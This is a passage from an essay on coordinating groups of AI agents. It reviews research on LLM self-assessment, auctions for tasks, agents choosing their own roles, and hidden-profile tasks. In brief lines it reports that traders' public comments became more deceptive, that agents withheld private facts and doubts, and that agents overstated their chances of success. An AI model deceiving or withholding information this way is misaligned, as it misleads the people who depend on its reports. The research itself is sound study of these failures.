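Better tools made a much clearer difference. In an environment where it could run tests and revise its work, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks. In another set-up, with twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million when it solved 24. If more computing can raise the success rate this much, a bid with one price and one probability leaves out most of what the asker needs to know. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually state their chance of success at each of several budgets.

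### Harder tasks and newer models

The six models date from the second half of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Tests on other tasks and newer models show that the errors persist, though their direction can change.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose, but it got no better at ranking the tasks by its chance of success. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their stated chances of success, so the main problem was their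 estimates.

On harder tasks, models that had been too cautious became overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 programming tasks that often required changes to several files in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Claude Opus 4.5, which had slightly underestimated itself in MarketBench, solved 27% of these tasks but gave its finished patches a 61% chance of being correct. Raising its forecasts to correct for the MarketBench results would have made them less accurate on these tasks.

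Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks. For the three models tested, the ranking scores for forecasts made beforehand were between 0.53 and 0.64. All three made the same prediction of success or failure in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These forecasts would have given an auction very little useful information for choosing among the models.

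In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested a more recent large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. All three overestimated their chances of success, GLM-5.2 by 13 to 15 percentage points and the weakest by 38 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. When two agents state the same chance, the cheaper one would win the auction, and a small model is usually cheaper to run.

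The gap was even larger on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave an average chance of 61.7% for the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, but settled nine of them (10.3%). This test was especially likely to show overconfidence because the model chose the problems and would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated, as would bidders who choose their own jobs.

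The agent's forecasts were still informative, with a ranking score of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. An asker with a limited budget could use such forecasts to decide what to try first, but would lose a lot of money by paying for attempts as if the stated chances were accurate.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but that newer models were not always better calibrated. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester, so good calibration is possible, at least on multiple-choice questions.

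Developers can also train agents to predict their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to play text-based household games and state its confidence at each step. Its reward included 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the game ends in success and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this term is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model played no worse. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first skill is more useful for bidding, since an agent bids before it starts.

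These games are similar, and it is unclear how well the skill would carry over to unfamiliar work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the concern that training a model to judge its ability may change that ability.

### Auctions that check the bids

An auction makes errors in self-assessment worse because it selects the most attractive bid. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of success, and each is equally likely to think it has 80% or 40%. The chance that at least one thinks it has 80% is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If their costs are equal, the winner will nearly always claim an 80% chance of success when it has 60%, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

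One remedy is for the auctioneer to correct the bids. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), two models state their confidence in each part of a question, and the system adjusts these estimates using records of how often models were right on similar questions. It then chooses the better bid after allowing for cost. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | One strong model | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
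|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Figures in research papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tasks when bids were uncorrected, but better on all five when they were corrected. The gain was only 0.2 points on scientific programming, where the records came from a different kind of programming. Part of the gain on the exam questions came from splitting them up, which raised accuracy to 70.0% without any auction. The 71.9% also depended on telling the system which earlier answers were right. Still, the last two columns are good evidence that an auction needs better information than the agents' unaided estimates.

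The auctioneer in this scheme must keep records on every agent, as a good orchestrator would. Fradkin and Krishnan recommend a similar mixture, in which agents bid and the asker weights each bid by the agent's past accuracy and reputation. This doesn't work for a new agent, which has no record, and an old record may be misleading once the agent's model has been replaced.

Another approach is to ask agents for something the asker can inspect. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen3 models of different sizes bid by writing a short plan for each task. The system estimates cost from the model's price and the plan's length, and value from the plan's wording and the scores all four models give it. The plan with the best balance of value and cost wins, but before the winner is chosen, cheaper models can revise their plans after seeing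 winning and losing plans from earlier auctions.

This method solved 67.3% of search tasks, at 42% lower cost than the largest model alone, which solved 63.8%. It solved 61.1% of programming tasks, at 25% lower cost than the largest model, which solved 58.4%. Most of the gain in accuracy on search tasks remained when the models could not revise their plans. The largest model also contributed as a judge, even when a smaller model won the job.

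Agents in these strategy auctions don't have to know their own chances of success. An agent's plan shows whether it has understood the task, and other models can notice a mistake the bidder missed. Fradkin and Krishnan say this is not strictly a market, since the agents never price their work. The auctions also lose one advantage of prices, because the mechanic with the good ear would have trouble justifying his hunch in a written plan.

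Agents can also learn what to bid from the money they make. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents sell unfinished work to one another, as in Economy of Minds, but each agent has a small neural network that sets its bids. The network learns what the agent's output usually sells for, subtracts the cost of producing it to estimate what the unfinished work is worth, and bids somewhat less to leave a profit. In the version that worked best on research questions, an agent bids closer to this estimate after losing an auction and further below it after winning.

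This avoids asking a language model for its odds, but the research test still relied on a centre. Another language model first rated how relevant each agent was to the current state of the work, and the agents based their bids on those ratings. The rating accounted for nearly half the total cost. The agents also needed many rounds of practice before their bids were very informative, so the method, like Economy of Minds, suits recurring work.

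## Experiments comparing central assignment with self-organised agents

Auctions that correct bids or compare plans still need someone at the centre. An experimenter can find out what the centre contributes by leaving out prices and changing only who decides what each agent does.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tried four ways to divide a task among language models:

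- A coordinator reads the task and gives every other agent a role. They then all work at once.
- The agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- All the agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements and then make a final choice.
- All the agents choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

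The easiest tasks stay within one field, such as a security review. Harder ones combine two fields, or have phases that depend on one another, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In the hardest, a chief executive, a legal team and a finance chief want different things, and there is no single right answer. A separate model gave each result a grade from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

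In a pilot on the two hardest levels, eight GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 0.724 when they took turns, 0.640 under a coordinator, 0.510 when they announced their intentions and 0.503 when they all chose at once. Agents that all choose at once can duplicate roles. If eight agents each pick one of eight roles at random, they fill about five on average and leave the rest undone. A coordinator or taking turns prevents this.

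Dochkina then compared the two better arrangements on tasks with several phases, using 16 agents.

| Model | Agents take turns and choose roles | Coordinator assigns roles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | 14% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 12% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 12% |

These gains may have little to do with who chose the roles. The agents that took turns could read finished work. The coordinator wrote its plan before any work had started, and its workers could not see each other's work. The experiment did not include a coordinator that reads each piece of work as it comes in and then assigns the next role. If such a coordinator did as well as the agents choosing their own roles, the whole gain would come from seeing the work.

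Finished work also contains far more information than a price. The cannery in Hayek's example learns one number about tin, whereas the sixteenth agent here can read up to 15 complete contributions. Between them, 16 agents may have to read 120 contributions, and 256 agents would have to read 32,640. The last agent in the line is more like a single agent that keeps track of the whole job, so the result does not support Hayek's claim that people can coordinate while knowing very little about one another's circumstances.

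Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice than with fixed roles (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Yet GLM-5 gained 12% from choosing its own roles when it could read other agents' earlier work, and the small GPT-4.1-mini also did best that way. Weaker models may benefit more from seeing that work than from having their roles assigned.

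Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. An agent that sits out resembles a bidder that stays out of an auction. Sitting out is a sign of self-knowledge only if the agent would have added little, and we can't tell that from these figures.

The scores call for some caution. Claude's gain of 0.108 is less than two points out of 16, and the tasks were invented. The judge may score longer answers higher, as Dochkina acknowledges. It also gives higher scores for coherence, and agents that read one another's work will probably produce a more coherent document even if its contents are no better.

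### Which tasks gain from a centre

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models on six sets of tasks with measurable results, such as fixing software bugs and finding facts on the web, so the scores depended less on a judge's taste. They compared a single agent with several ways to organise a group, and gave each arrangement the same tools and about the same computing budget. The group arrangements included one where agents reported only to a central orchestrator and one where peers debated until they agreed. The table gives average scores in percent for five of the sets.

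| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software bugs | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The orchestrated groups and the peer groups never scored more than about five points apart. Replacing a single agent with an orchestrated group changed scores much more, from a gain of 28 points on financial analysis to a loss of 29 on planning. In these tests, the choice between an orchestrator and peers mattered less than whether the task was worth splitting.

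Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although all the agents could already see the inventory. The group used much of its budget on messages, when the task needed almost none.

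On a sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer, the orchestrator scored 27.8% and a single agent scored 34.4%. That set and the software set had only 20 problems each, so small differences in scores on them are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. They tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models solve more tasks alone, so if the same threshold applies to them, fewer jobs will now benefit from any kind of agent group. This fits Anthropic's recent advice to merge sub-agents.

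The study also reports that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among agents that worked separately and had their answers joined without checking, 7.8 among peers and 4.4 under an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. On average, the separate agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, so the separate agents failed only 63.0/53.4 ≈ 1.2 times as often.

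Agents that worked separately left out something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for orchestrated groups. The orchestrated groups lost the fewest details, whereas a critic of top-down splitting would expect them to lose the most. However, the agents had the same tools, so one could often look up what another had missed.

### Facts that only one member has

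Hayek's problem arises when facts are scattered and nobody can look them all up. The nearest experimental equivalent is the hidden-profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. One example is the choice between a hill, a town and a city, in which the shared facts pointed to the wrong place.

It belongs to HiddenBench, the set of 65 decisions that Li and colleagues gave to language models. To build most of the set, they had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one member's share. A group that fails such a task has probably failed to pool its facts, since the reasoning is easy enough for one agent.

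They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| | Scattered facts, before discussion | Scattered facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts. Across all 65 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, more than twice the average for the 15 models.

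Groups fail partly because a fact that everyone knows is more likely to be mentioned than a fact that only one member knows. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The group will hear a fact that everyone knows with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, but a fact that only one member knows with probability 30%. If each member holds one unique fact and the decision needs all four, the group will hear them all less than 1% of the time. With seven members, the chance of hearing a shared fact rises to 92% and the chance of hearing any one unique fact stays at 30%, but the chance of hearing all seven unique facts falls to about 0.02%.

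When several members repeat the same facts in the first few messages and reach the same conclusion, the others tend to agree before they have said what they know. More discussion may then only strengthen a wrong consensus. GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Telling agents that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the accuracy of a single agent with all the facts.

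People seem better than AI agents at getting minority views heard. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and AI groups on a logic puzzle in which players choose cards to test a rule. When only one member had picked a card at the start, human groups almost always brought it up early, while AI groups often never mentioned it. This looks much like a failure to share private facts, although an agent's choice of card is an opinion.

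A centre can help without knowing the facts or assigning work. When Li and colleagues added a secretary that summarised after each round what members had disclosed, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 17% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 4% to 24% for GPT-4.1. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of people choosing a candidate revealed more of their private information when an AI facilitator guided the whole group. Such a centre does little of what Hayek objected to, because those who have the facts still judge which ones matter.

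Appointing a critic is less reliable. Telling one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Scattered facts can also be an advantage. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gave agents different evidence about questions from prediction markets and had them exchange excerpts from their reasoning. On one question, agents with identical evidence all settled on the same wrong forecast, while agents with different evidence corrected one another. Discussion helped little when all the agents had read the same material, and agents had to share their reasons to pass on what they knew.

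Hidden-profile tasks exaggerate how often groups go wrong, because the shared facts are chosen to mislead. In ordinary decisions, what everyone knows is often a good guide. The tasks are also easier than Hayek's problem in some respects, because each agent has only a handful of facts, can state all of them in a sentence, and faces no changes during the discussion.

### When agents know the data are split

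Agents in a hidden-profile task may keep information to themselves because they don't realise that only they have it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rules out this explanation. It divides the data for a calculation equally among 2 to 100 agents, tells them the task and lets them communicate as they like. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one agent to collect a result from each of the others. Others, such as computing running totals, depend mainly on an agent's neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a long list, may need data from every agent. The table gives success rates in percent for gpt-oss-120b.

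| Type of task | One agent with all the data | Ten agents with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| Collect one result from each agent | 76.7 | 51.3 |
| Exchange data with neighbours | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| Exchange data with everyone | 60.0 | 9.0 |

The scoring was strict because every agent had to submit the complete answer, whereas an asker needs only one correct copy. But the agents also made mistakes that a better scoring rule would not remove. Many submitted too early, including one that had contacted only 28 of the other agents in a group of 100. Others received all the data and then miscalculated. Collecting facts from their holders is therefore not enough, at least when combining them takes more than a simple judgement.

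The agents sometimes created a centre for themselves. When the task was to find the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent without being told to, and this worked well. On the hardest tasks, a self-chosen leader made results worse because it had the same problem of limited attention as an appointed planner and received more data than it could handle.

### Paying models to share during training

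Some of these failures may reflect how developers train models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained three small models on a game in which several agents must choose the best of four options, and each sees only part of a table of ratings. An agent earns a reward when it shares a true rating that makes the right option look more likely to the others. If the rating raises that option's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits, one for each listener. Repeating what everyone knows earns nothing. An agent can also earn a reward for asking a teammate for a useful rating.

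This works much like an information market, with training rewards in place of money. After training on ratings alone, Qwen3-8B improved from 64.2% to 75.0% on HiddenBench. When only the team's final choice earned a reward, it reached 67.3%. Paying for individual facts also did better for Qwen3-4B, though slightly worse for Gemma-3-4B. (The starting scores are too high to compare directly with the 30.1% average in the original tests.)

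Training changed the agents' behaviour less than one might expect from the scores. Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 68.5% of their private facts before training and 74.3% afterwards, and in a separate check, agents withheld information about as often as before. The method also needs a program that has the right answer and can calculate the value of each fact.

### What a direct test would need

These experiments cover different parts of the dispute. Li and colleagues tested open discussion and Galanis tested trading, but they used different facts. MarketBench compared a central router with an auction on software bugs that every agent could read in full. Chu and Shen came closest to a direct comparison because they changed how agents communicated while keeping the evidence and the limit on message length the same, but their agents never bid for anything.

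A direct test would divide the same facts among the agents in each of three groups: one where an asker splits the question, one where the agents discuss it openly, and one where they bid to contribute. A single agent with all the facts would show the best result to expect.

No group should start with an advantage in knowledge. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which simulates both kinds of economy, warns against giving a planner the true state of affairs while the market has to discover it, or the reverse. Its own simulation only partly meets that standard, because the planner knows what inputs each industry needs and how much each can produce. In a test of question-splitting, the equivalent mistake would be giving the asker a list of who knows what while bidders have to work out whether their facts matter. The asker can also learn the right answer from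 the payments if the market rewards agents according to that answer before the asker has decided.

Bidders also need a reason to share what they know, so the scheme has to reward them for facts that nobody requested, and it must not reward secrecy. When Galanis told traders what had happened in earlier markets, accuracy did not improve and their public comments became more deceptive.

The budget should count every word each time an agent writes or reads it. Suppose 20 agents and an asker share a budget of 10,000 words, and the main question takes 50 words, each sub-question 30 and each fact 20.

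| Arrangement | Cost of getting started | Cost of each fact | Facts the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker sends sub-questions | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Asker attaches the main question to each | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| Agents discuss openly | 1,050 | 420 | 21 |
| Agents offer facts to the asker | 1,050 | 40 | 223 |

Discussion uses a lot of computation because every agent reads every message. Making offers seems to use little, but the last row leaves out prices, stakes and the effort agents make to decide whether to come forward. A limit on the number of messages would hide all these differences and favour discussion.

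The test should include several kinds of fact, because no arrangement is likely to do best on all of them. Bidding will probably have its clearest advantage with facts like the height of the school coaches, while direct questions will probably have theirs with facts like the two connector types.

Researchers also need to know where each fact was lost. They can record whether its holder mentioned it, whether it reached the asker and whether the asker used it correctly. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it found all 25, so the three errors were not failures of communication. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers another method. In each round, every agent writes a private answer, publishes an answer that may differ from it, and chooses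 whether to show the group one of its documents. Researchers can then see when an agent withholds its doubts.

The test would need about 350 decisions in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% accuracy. Researchers should run it once with agents that share one goal, and again with agents that work for different owners and have reason to hide information.

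Hayek expected central planning to do worst when circumstances change, so some runs should change a fact halfway through. For example, the hospital's emergency department could move in March instead of May. An agent that has already answered its question then has news nobody asked for, and researchers can see whether the news arrives before the decision.
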